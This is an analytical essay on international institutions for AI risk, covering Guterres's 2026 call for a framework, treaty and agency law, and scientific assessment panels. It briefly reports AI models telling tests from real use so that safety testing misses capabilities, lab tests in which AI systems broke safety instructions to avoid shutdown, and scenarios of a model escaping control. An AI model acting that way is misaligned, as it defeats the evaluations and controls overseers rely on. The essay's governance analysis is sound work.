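# International institutions for monitoring AI risks: whether global functions need a treaty or an agency

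## What an international body for AI risk would do

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree on a common way of managing AI risks. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government. Reports differ on what he asked for. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, backed by "independent and credible oversight". *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), from the UN's own news service, reports that he asked them only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which is a much smaller request. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to clarify which he meant.

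He listed six things the framework should contain. States would agree on safety measures, ways of testing models, safeguards and standards, and a minimum of transparency. An independent party would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and every country would get the support it needs to put the rest into practice. The list does not settle whether the framework would be legally binding or who would evaluate the models. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had suggested that it would not be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill described a framework that countries could use to build up their own safety arrangements. That is what the UN is proposing, but member states would write the framework and could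 make it firmer or weaker than Gill expects. Neither man named an existing body or proposed a new one to oversee the models.

The summit did not fill these gaps, and its organisers had not meant it to. They planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. The summit produced a Bridgetown Call to Action, which, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. An AFP report in the Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That may well be true of binding regulation, but it is less clearly true of the rest of Guterres's list, much of which governments could do without regulating anyone.

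### Why one country cannot manage some of the risks alone

Most of this debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A model drops behind the frontier when better ones appear, even if it has not changed, so any international rule about frontier models needs somebody to keep deciding which models it covers. Guterres did not address this difficulty when he told the Security Council on 24 November that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

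Countries can deal with many AI risks on their own. If a welfare office uses a biased scoring system, the office and the people it harms are under the same courts and parliament, which can stop it. The case for international work rests on risks that national law does not control. This happens in two different ways.

One reason for an international body is that AI harms can cross borders. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador and co-chair of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, says in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. Their models, and the people who misuse them, can reach every other country. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Secretary-General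 António Guterres appointed that year, warns that AI tools can spread across the world almost instantly, while national regulation typically ends at the border. The group's concerns included easier access to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, floods of harmful automated messages that damage markets and public institutions, and an AI system that escapes human control.

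At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, considered a case in which an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She said the frontier laboratory that built the agent should cover the damage. She also said her government should have a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models in a crisis, and that this should be a condition of sale. Such a switch would help in some cases, but it would not stop an attack that someone launches from abroad with a model Barbados never bought. Barbados would also struggle to enforce its law against a developer with no business in the country. Most small states cannot count on detecting such an attack quickly either. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

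The other way is competition. Suppose two developers would each like to spend six more months testing their next model. If both wait, neither loses ground. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the public gets a hastily tested model anyway. Each has a reason to hurry, even though both would prefer the delay. A national law can make both wait only if they are in the same country, and a government that fears a rival country will hesitate to pass such a law at all. In September 2026, Guterres said that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not address the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

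The argument from competition is limited because it assumes developers would slow down if they could be sure their rivals would too. Some say they would. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk of SpaceX. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Express Tribune. Reassurance about rivals will not move a company that does not want to slow down, so only a rule with a penalty would make a difference to it.

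Harm that crosses borders and a race between countries call for different measures. Against cross-border harm, countries need early warnings, common knowledge and help when something goes wrong, and most of them want these out of self-interest. Against a race, they need promises that rivals can check. If nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, those two governments might be able to deal with the race between themselves, but other governments would then live with risks over which they had no say. Mottley's complaint was that small states rarely get to comment on the rules that affect them.

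### Seven functions, and the four that concern risk

The most useful starting point for what an international body might do is still the list of seven "institutional functions" in the interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body (2023). These are tasks that should be carried out internationally, regardless of who does them. The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* web page. It launched the report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after Guterres appointed its members.

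| Function in the interim report | What it involves | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the direction of AI | Independent expert reports, perhaps every six months | Assessment |
| 2. Make governance efforts compatible | A global framework, endorsed at the UN, that links national rules to each other and to international norms | Harmonisation |
| 3. Harmonise standards | Common technical standards, safety frameworks and risk management frameworks | Harmonisation |
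| 4. Help countries use AI | Support for testing and deployment across borders, liability rules, training of officials | Mainly about benefits |
| 5. Pool resources | Shared talent, computing power, data and open models | Mainly about benefits |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Watching for risks, reporting incidents, coordinating in an emergency | Monitoring; emergency coordination |
| 7. Secure compliance | Binding or non-binding norms, reporting by states, dispute settlement | Affects all the others |

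This leaves four tasks directly concerned with risk: assessment, harmonisation, monitoring and emergency coordination. Sharing the benefits of AI matters greatly to developing countries, but it raises questions of money and development policy more than of safety. Compliance is hard to treat as a separate task because it requires an existing commitment, and it comes up wherever states or companies make promises under the other headings.

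Assessment is a periodic expert summary of what is known about AI capabilities and risks. A finance ministry that must decide whether banks may use AI agents cannot test every model on the market, so it relies on assessments made by others. The Advisory Body took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its example. It added that the experts would need arrangements with companies for access to information, so even writing reports would depend on the cooperation of the firms under study.

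Harmonisation aims to make national or company standards, tests and safety frameworks compatible, or at least equivalent. Parents can buy a child's car seat from abroad, for example, because their own country accepts the crash test it passed. Guterres made the same point about AI in Geneva in July, saying that when countries align on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology" (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). Countries can do this without having the same laws, and in Bridgetown he asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology while accepting that national approaches will differ (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Advisory Body, however, warned against too much emphasis on technical compatibility without parallel progress on norms. Two countries may run identical tests and still disagree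 about which results should keep a model off the market.

Monitoring means continuously collecting information about how companies develop AI, how people use it and what goes wrong. Doctors report the side effects of medicines in this way, and fifty reports of a rash from several countries may point to a bad batch when a single report would mean very little. Similarly, a bank that notices a strange intrusion by an AI agent learns more if somebody is collecting reports from other banks. The Advisory Body pointed to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance and the reporting practices of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. It also suggested a "techno-prudential" model, based on the way central banks watch for weaknesses across the whole financial system.

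The Advisory Body put emergency coordination under the same heading as monitoring, but monitoring can take months and still be useful, while an emergency requires the right people to act together within hours. If a model escaped its developer's control and was running on servers in five countries, someone would have to know whom to call in each country, and those people would need the authority to shut the servers down. The Advisory Body wanted states to maintain a collective response capacity, including "off-switches". Guterres's six items in Bridgetown include no such capacity, although he did ask for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

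The Advisory Body also estimated how long states might need to set up these tasks. It allowed 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment and scanning for future risks, and 12 to 24 months for standards and policy harmonisation. It allowed more than 36 months for emergency response and for monitoring that includes verification (checking whether AI systems comply with international law). It called these only "possible" timeframes. The order is plausible because experts with some data can write a report, but verification requires states and companies to show outsiders things they would rather keep private.

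### Functions before form

The Advisory Body listed the tasks but declined to say what sort of institution should perform them. It said it had taken a "form follows function" approach and would not yet propose a single model, since individual institutions or a network of them could do the work. It looked at eleven existing organisations, including the IAEA, the IPCC and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and concluded that none was suitable to copy exactly.

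It makes sense to define the tasks before choosing an institution, because people who start with the institution usually pick a famous one and take on all its features together. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" is asking for inspectors, a permanent staff and a treaty, and may not notice that assessment needs no inspectors. An "IPCC for AI" would produce reports but give governments no one to contact if a model escaped human control. If governments put all four tasks into one agreement, the work that could begin within a year would also have to wait for the work that takes more than three.

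Yet the principle is hard to follow, and the interim report itself takes several positions on form. It says that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure", that the public interest requires binding norms enforced by member states, and that its proposed global framework may need an international agreement. A review of the report in Tech Policy Press raised the alternative of letting existing UN bodies adapt the rules that already bind states and companies. Form also limits function. A body without legal powers can ask to see a company's safety tests but cannot insist, so a government that rules out binding commitments also rules out some kinds of monitoring, even if it lists them among the body's functions. The sensible approach is to choose the task first and the form second, then check whether the task is still possible in that form.

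The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, in 2024, followed the same sequence, presenting its proposals for cooperation before its reflections on institutional models. It recommended modest measures, which the UN called "light institutional mechanisms", and did not recommend an agency. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the report with helping to bring about the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. Institutions therefore now exist for part of the first function, and Guterres's call reopens the question of what form the others should take.

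Whether governments need a treaty and whether they need a standing agency are separate questions, though public debate tends to treat them as one. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. A standing agency is a permanent international organisation with its own staff, budget and mandate. Each of the four functions may need a treaty, an agency, both or neither, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all four.

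## What a treaty is, what an agency is, and what lies between

When Amandeep Singh Gill described the UN's planned AI framework as "not a treaty", he was talking about its legal force, which does not depend on its name. The UN's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make and leave treaties, applies to any binding written agreement between states, whatever its title. The UN's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. The 1984 "Joint Declaration" in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong is a treaty. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not, because the governments that adopted it meant only to state their aspirations.

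Only states, and international organisations with the power to make treaties, can be parties to a treaty. Private companies build most frontier AI models, and a treaty can regulate them only through governments, which promise the other parties that they will pass laws and enforce them on firms in their territory. If governments and laboratories sign the same charter, they have not made a treaty with each other, even if they take it seriously.

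### How states make a treaty, and how they leave it

Suppose thirty governments want developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and to share the results with each other. Their diplomats negotiate a text and then adopt it. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind anyone. At an international conference, adoption requires two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside such a conference, every state that took part in the drafting has to agree.

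Next, governments sign the treaty. A signature binds a state immediately if the parties want it to, but large treaties usually also require ratification. Until it ratifies, a signatory's only duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A government that signed the testing treaty and then told its laboratories to destroy their old test results would probably be in breach, but one that had not yet begun testing would not be.

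Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. The delay between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so an American president's signature is weak evidence that the country will join. States that did not sign can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

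A treaty enters into force when it meets its own conditions, typically a minimum number of ratifications. If the text contains no such condition, every negotiating state has to consent first. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. An AI treaty that needed only a few ratifications could start quickly, but without the countries where the frontier developers are. If it required both the United States and China, either could stop it from ever starting. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, and it has never entered into force. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait.

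A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some part of the text. For example, it might accept the duty to test but exclude military models. The treaty can forbid reservations, and a reservation that conflicts with the treaty's purpose is invalid even if the treaty allows reservations. Other states normally have twelve months to object, after which they are treated as having accepted the reservation. But if a treaty is among a few states that each joined only because the whole text would bind the others, all of them must accept the reservation. An agreement between AI rivals could well be of this kind.

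Once the treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to. States that have not joined have no duties under it. An amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. One remedy is a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. To protect the ozone layer, governments adopted a convention of mostly general commitments in 1985, then added precise limits on chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later. According to the UN's guide, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster, although each state still has to consent to each one.

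Most treaties have a clause on withdrawal. In many arms control agreements, a party may leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice, during which developers may release several frontier models.

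The treaty rules on breach suit an AI race fairly well. If one party violates an essential provision, and this radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend its own duties. A country that had held back its developers would not have to keep doing so after a rival secretly trained a prohibited model. But it would need to know about the model, because suspicion alone does not release a country from its duties.

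### Three ways to create an agency

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines an international organisation in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* as a body established by a treaty or another instrument under international law, with its own legal personality. Having staff and a budget is not enough to make a body an international organisation in law. Legal personality lets the organisation sign contracts and be held responsible for its wrongs in its own name. Its members can include "other entities" besides states, so the definition would not prevent an AI agency from admitting companies.

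The most solid way to create an agency is through a founding treaty, as governments did with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members take on a legal duty to pay their share of the budget, and they can give the agency powers over themselves. They also have to complete every step from negotiation to entry into force. The WHO's constitution took effect quickly, in April 1948, after governments signed it in July 1946.

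Governments can avoid most of this by using an organisation they already have. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can set up subsidiary bodies by resolution. It used resolutions to create the UN Environment Programme in 1972 and the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025. No state has to ratify anything, because all of them accepted the Charter when they joined the UN. However, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) notes that the Assembly has no formal power to legislate. It can instruct a new body to collect safety tests, but it cannot oblige a government or a laboratory to hand them over.

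The lightest option is a charter without legal force. The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, within months of the worst of the financial crisis, and its charter, by its own terms, creates no legal rights or obligations. The Board still has a permanent secretariat in Basel, which the Bank for International Settlements hosts and funds. In a conference paper, Vabulas and Snidal (2014) class bodies that lack a formal treaty, a permanent secretariat or both as informal intergovernmental organisations. They treat these bodies as important in their own right, not only as stepping stones to formal organisations.

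### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues offer the most useful way to compare these arrangements, which is by their degrees of obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states, so their conduct is open to challenge under international law. Precision means that the rule makes clear what they must do. Delegation means that states have given a third party authority to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it or make further rules.

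The testing agreement illustrates all three. One clause might say that each state "shall" make developers test any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to train. This clause is binding and precise, and it delegates nothing. If the negotiators change "shall" to "should", the obligation disappears while the content stays the same. If they replace the computing threshold with the words "dangerous models", the clause loses its precision. If they then appoint an expert panel to decide which models are dangerous, they add delegation.

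States have many ways to weaken an obligation without removing it. Under the UN climate convention, parties must act to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. Members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues observe that some provisions are so general that nobody can tell whether a state has complied. A government could therefore ratify an AI treaty that commits it to almost nothing.

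Precision does not always make a rule stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. Similarly, a developer can avoid a computing threshold for AI by training a model that falls just under it. In domestic law, courts can apply vague rules to new cases. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have worked out over time what that covers. There is often no such court for disputes between states, and each government interprets its own duties.

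For this reason, Abbott and colleagues regard an imprecise rule with a strong third party to apply it as an effective response to uncertainty. This approach seems to suit frontier AI, because any list of tests in a treaty would soon be out of date. But it gives the third party more power, which some governments will resist. In the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that precision may be a sign of a high level of legalisation but a low level of delegation.

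Broadly, a treaty is high on obligation and an agency is high on delegation, and states can have either without the other. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The World Bank has considerable freedom in its operations but few binding rules on how its members behave.

This independence has limits. Abbott and colleagues find that strong delegation, such as a court has, almost never exists where legal obligation is low. Bodies without binding rules usually have administrative or operational powers. A non-binding AI agency could therefore collect incident reports, publish comparisons and train officials, but it probably could not settle a dispute between two governments over whether a model was too dangerous to release. A large staff does not prove strong delegation either.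 A secretariat may do little more than organise meetings, while three arbitrators with no permanent office can issue a binding decision.

Some scholars reject the idea of degrees. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe legal positivists, who hold that a rule either binds or does not, and sociologically minded critics, who think the three properties distract from how rules work in practice. They sensibly answer that a judge deciding a case needs to know whether the rule is binding, but that the scale is more useful to negotiators, who are still writing the rule and can make it firmer or weaker in several ways. The scale is therefore more useful to governments considering an AI agreement.

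### Why states often choose not to bind themselves

In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal asked when states prefer the weaker forms. By hard law they mean rules that are binding and precise and that delegate authority to interpret and implement them. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects, so it includes vague treaties as well as non-binding instruments such as declarations and codes. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise the argument, states tend to choose hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. A binding promise is more credible because breaking it damages a state's reputation and may bring legal sanctions. If the state has also written the promise into its own law, people at home can hold it to account.

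Soft law becomes more attractive as agreement gets harder to reach. Abbott and Snidal point to many parties, uncertain facts, difficult ratification, politically charged subjects and unequal gains among states. Under these conditions, a non-binding text is quicker to negotiate, infringes less on sovereignty and is easier to revise. It may even be more ambitious, because governments will sometimes promise more when they do not fear a lawsuit.

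AI has nearly every feature on both lists. The temptation to cheat in a race between developers is strong and the damage could be severe, which favours hard law. But the facts are uncertain, the subject touches on national security, and the United States and China would have far more to give up than most other countries, which favours soft law. The theory is therefore more helpful for one task at a time than for AI as a whole, since a government might gain a great deal by cheating on a limit to training but very little by cheating on a shared glossary.

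Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, offers another, less flattering explanation, which is that states often choose informal bodies because they let independent officials in powerful states keep control of their own international work and help politicians get around opponents at home. Roger supports this with a statistical analysis of formal and informal organisations created since 1950. Both explanations can be true. But if Roger is right, the fact that governments chose an informal body for a task is poor evidence that the task suits one, since ministers may simply have wanted to avoid involving their parliament.

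Non-binding texts can lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) was explicitly aspirational, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out many of its ideas. Defenders of voluntary AI commitments can hope for the same, but Shaffer and Pollack warn that this happens mostly where powerful states agree. Where they disagree, each may promote new rules in whichever forum suits it to undermine the rules it dislikes, as the United States and the European Union did in their dispute over genetically modified food. If the United States and China each sponsored their own AI safety standards, there could be plenty of soft law but less harmonisation.

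### Sorting existing institutions

The table below shows whether each institution's main rules on conduct are binding and whether a standing body looks after them. "Standing body" is slightly wider than "standing agency" because it includes permanent secretariats that depend on another organisation for their staff or money.

| | Standing body | No standing body of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on conduct | World Trade Organization: detailed trade rules and a system for settling disputes. IAEA: inspections under agreements with states. | 1963 test-ban treaty: a clear prohibition that the parties oversee themselves. Council of Europe convention on AI: general duties for states that ratify, with a conference of the parties. |
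| No binding rules on conduct, or few | World Bank: loans and policies under a founding treaty. Financial Stability Board: recommendations on financial risk. IPCC: scientific reports on climate change. | Helsinki Final Act (1975): political promises by 35 states on borders, cooperation and human rights. Group of 7: regular meetings of leaders and ministers. |

Abbott and colleagues put the World Bank in that row despite its founding treaty, along with the UN's specialised agencies as a group, because a founding treaty may do little more than set up the organisation. It can settle who votes, who pays and what the staff may do while placing few limits on members' conduct. People who call for "an AI treaty" may therefore want either of two quite different things. A treaty to found an agency that writes reports would require money and some cooperation from governments, while a treaty to limit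 what developers may train would require governments to restrain some of their most valuable companies.

An institution can also move within the table, or have more influence than its position suggests. The World Bank's environmental assessment policies do not bind countries in general, but they bind a borrower once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets non-binding standards against money laundering, can make banks wary of an entire country by putting it on a public list. In both cases the pressure is financial. An AI body could have similar influence if insurers, cloud providers or export officials relied on its judgements, but very little otherwise.

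Binding institutions can be weaker than they look. Abbott and colleagues gave the World Trade Organization their highest rating on all three properties in 2000. In December 2019 its appeals body could no longer hear new cases, because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The rules were still binding, but a government that lost a dispute could now avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard. Full compliance may also not show that a treaty has had any effect. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who distinguishes complying with a rule from changing one's behaviour because of it. If every party to an AI treaty already tested its models in the way the treaty required, all would comply, but the treaty would not have made AI any safer.

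### Three questions for each function

Three questions about the work itself help to show what form each of the four functions needs.

A binding rule adds little unless it requires someone to do something they would rather refuse. Abbott and colleagues note that states and firms have their own reasons to follow a coordination standard, so long as they expect others to follow it too. For example, laboratories that want to compare test results will use a common format without a court to enforce it. If a company is reluctant, its government can compel it through national law, provided that government is willing to act. When the reluctant party is a government, the others need to offer it something in return for its cooperation, and a treaty is the usual way to make such a bargain credible.

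Some global functions require continuous work. An emergency team, for example, needs permanent staff, secure equipment and a budget that does not run out between summits, whereas a group of scientists can write a report and meet again the following year. The emergency staff do not necessarily need a new agency, because an existing organisation or a network of national offices might employ them. They also do not need a treaty if everyone who calls them does so willingly.

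Rivals may not trust each other's findings. American officials are unlikely to accept a Chinese ministry's word that a data centre is idle, and Chinese officials are just as unlikely to accept the same assurance from an American agency. An independent third party can help if both sides have a say in who works there and how they check. Two rivals can also inspect each other. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's sites without relying on an international agency. That arrangement suits two countries with large intelligence services. The case for a common body is much stronger with thirty countries, most of which could not judge a frontier model even if they were allowed into the laboratory.

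## Assessing the state of AI: scientific panels

Governments have taken assessment further than any of the other three functions. Two international groups of scientists now publish reports on the state of AI, and governments set up both without a new treaty or agency.

Assessment is distinct from monitoring and policymaking, though the three are easily confused. Suppose teams in a dozen countries have tested whether chatbots help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Assessors would compare the studies, work out why the results differ and state how much confidence the evidence deserves. A monitoring body would keep collecting reports of people who had tried to make such a virus with a chatbot's help. Policymakers would decide whether developers must block such questions, a decision assessors usually leave to them. Two scientists can agree on the evidence and still want different laws,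 and a government that dislikes a proposed law may reject the evidence along with it.

### How the IPCC works

The usual model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 (IPCC, 2024). It has no treaty of its own, so states had nothing to ratify. Governments adopted the UN climate convention only in 1992, and they still use the IPCC's assessments in their negotiations under it.

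The Panel's 195 members are governments. Their representatives meet in plenary to decide the budget and programme of work, and they elect a Bureau that gives scientific guidance. Hundreds of scientists write the reports as volunteers, in three groups that cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. They assess published research and do none of their own. They use fixed terms for certainty. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent.

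Each report goes through several drafts. Outside experts comment first, then experts and governments together, and then governments comment on the final version of the summary. For the 2007 report on impacts, 1,181 experts and 41 governments sent more than 40,000 comments.

Governments then endorse the report. They approve the Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists will read, line by line in a meeting with the scientists who drafted it. According to the IPCC (2024), the scientists are there to make sure that any change still agrees with the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording, so the scientists keep control of them.

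### What government approval gains and costs

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, similarly argues that strong political support helps the findings pass directly into national and international policy. It adds that the negotiation itself is useful because the officials who take part go on to work on the same subject at home and in other international meetings.

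Government approval makes a report less blunt. The governments present have to agree, so the most reluctant one has the most influence over an uncomfortable sentence. Pouget and colleagues mention an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of compromise, but they do not say whether it is fair.

Assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also take a long time. A delegate from Antigua and Barbuda pointed out, in a debate reported by Carbon Brief, that the last two assessment cycles each lasted about six and a half years. An assessment of that length begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 would finish in the middle of 2029.

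The current IPCC cycle shows that governments can delay a report before they have seen any of it. By October 2026 they had failed at six sessions in a row to agree on when the next three reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some governments want all three reports in 2028, in time for a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, as Bomzan (2026) explains in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Others say that this leaves less than three years for the work and would make the science fit a political timetable. The October session in Addis Ababa reduced seven possible schedules to four before the chair suspended it. When governments met again online in December, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the schedule once more, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. The dispute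 was about timing, not climate science, but it still affected the reports' authors. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, said that the uncertainty was stressful for them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The first international assessment of AI did not go through government approval. It began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, agreed to lead it.

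Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. Countries nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on the drafts. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative used this right in the interim report of May 2024, in a short dissent complaining that the report's tone was "excessively negative". An objection like that could have held up the summary at the IPCC, but this report came out six months after the summit.

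The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. Because AI was changing quickly, the writers published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

More than 30 people wrote the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to others. One of their main findings was that safety testing before release had become harder. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability. The report makes no policy recommendations.

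The report's weakness is its narrow institutional base. Britain alone wrote the procedures, and the secretariat is still divided between the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, and the published list includes China but not the United States.

### The UN's scientific panel

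The UN's panel has a much broader political base. The UN AI Advisory Body had proposed such a panel, and governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. They took almost a year to agree on the details, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers both the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

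The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any conflict of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The members must synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one summary report a year, which the UN General Assembly wants to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may add shorter briefs on particular subjects, but they cannot cover military AI. Excluding it leaves a serious gap in any assessment of global risk, though it probably made the resolution easier to agree on.

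Guterres chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the list. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer quotes the American side as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". This objection is odd because the panel has no authority over anyone, but a government may reasonably worry that shared findings will lead to shared rules. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had links to state institutions, including a large state-owned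 bank.

Two of the 40 members are from the United States, despite the vote, and two are from China. None of the four needs a government's permission to sign a finding.

### The first UN report and its reception

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. No government approved the text, which the members describe as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail.

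The members found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They reported that there was no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions. They cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also described how unevenly the technology is shared, with 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers located in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

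Some of the most useful passages present conflicting results side by side. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15 per cent, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A minister who had read only one of these studies would have been misled. The members also listed questions they could not answer with confidence, including how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether existing rules and codes for AI work in practice.

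Bengio and colleagues reported in February that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. By July, the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at more than a billion. The two groups may have counted differently, but the gap suggests that a yearly report can quickly go out of date and needs updates between editions.

The panel went beyond science and commented on policy. Its members wrote that the UN could play a "critical role" in coordinating global standards, and that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help poorer countries. These suggestions are mild, but a government that already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI will notice them.

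UN officials welcomed the report. "The science is here," Guterres said, in UN News' *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026). In a United Nations press release (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, said that the panel's account of unequal benefits was now "independently verified". That goes too far, because the members assessed other people's research but did not check it by testing models themselves.

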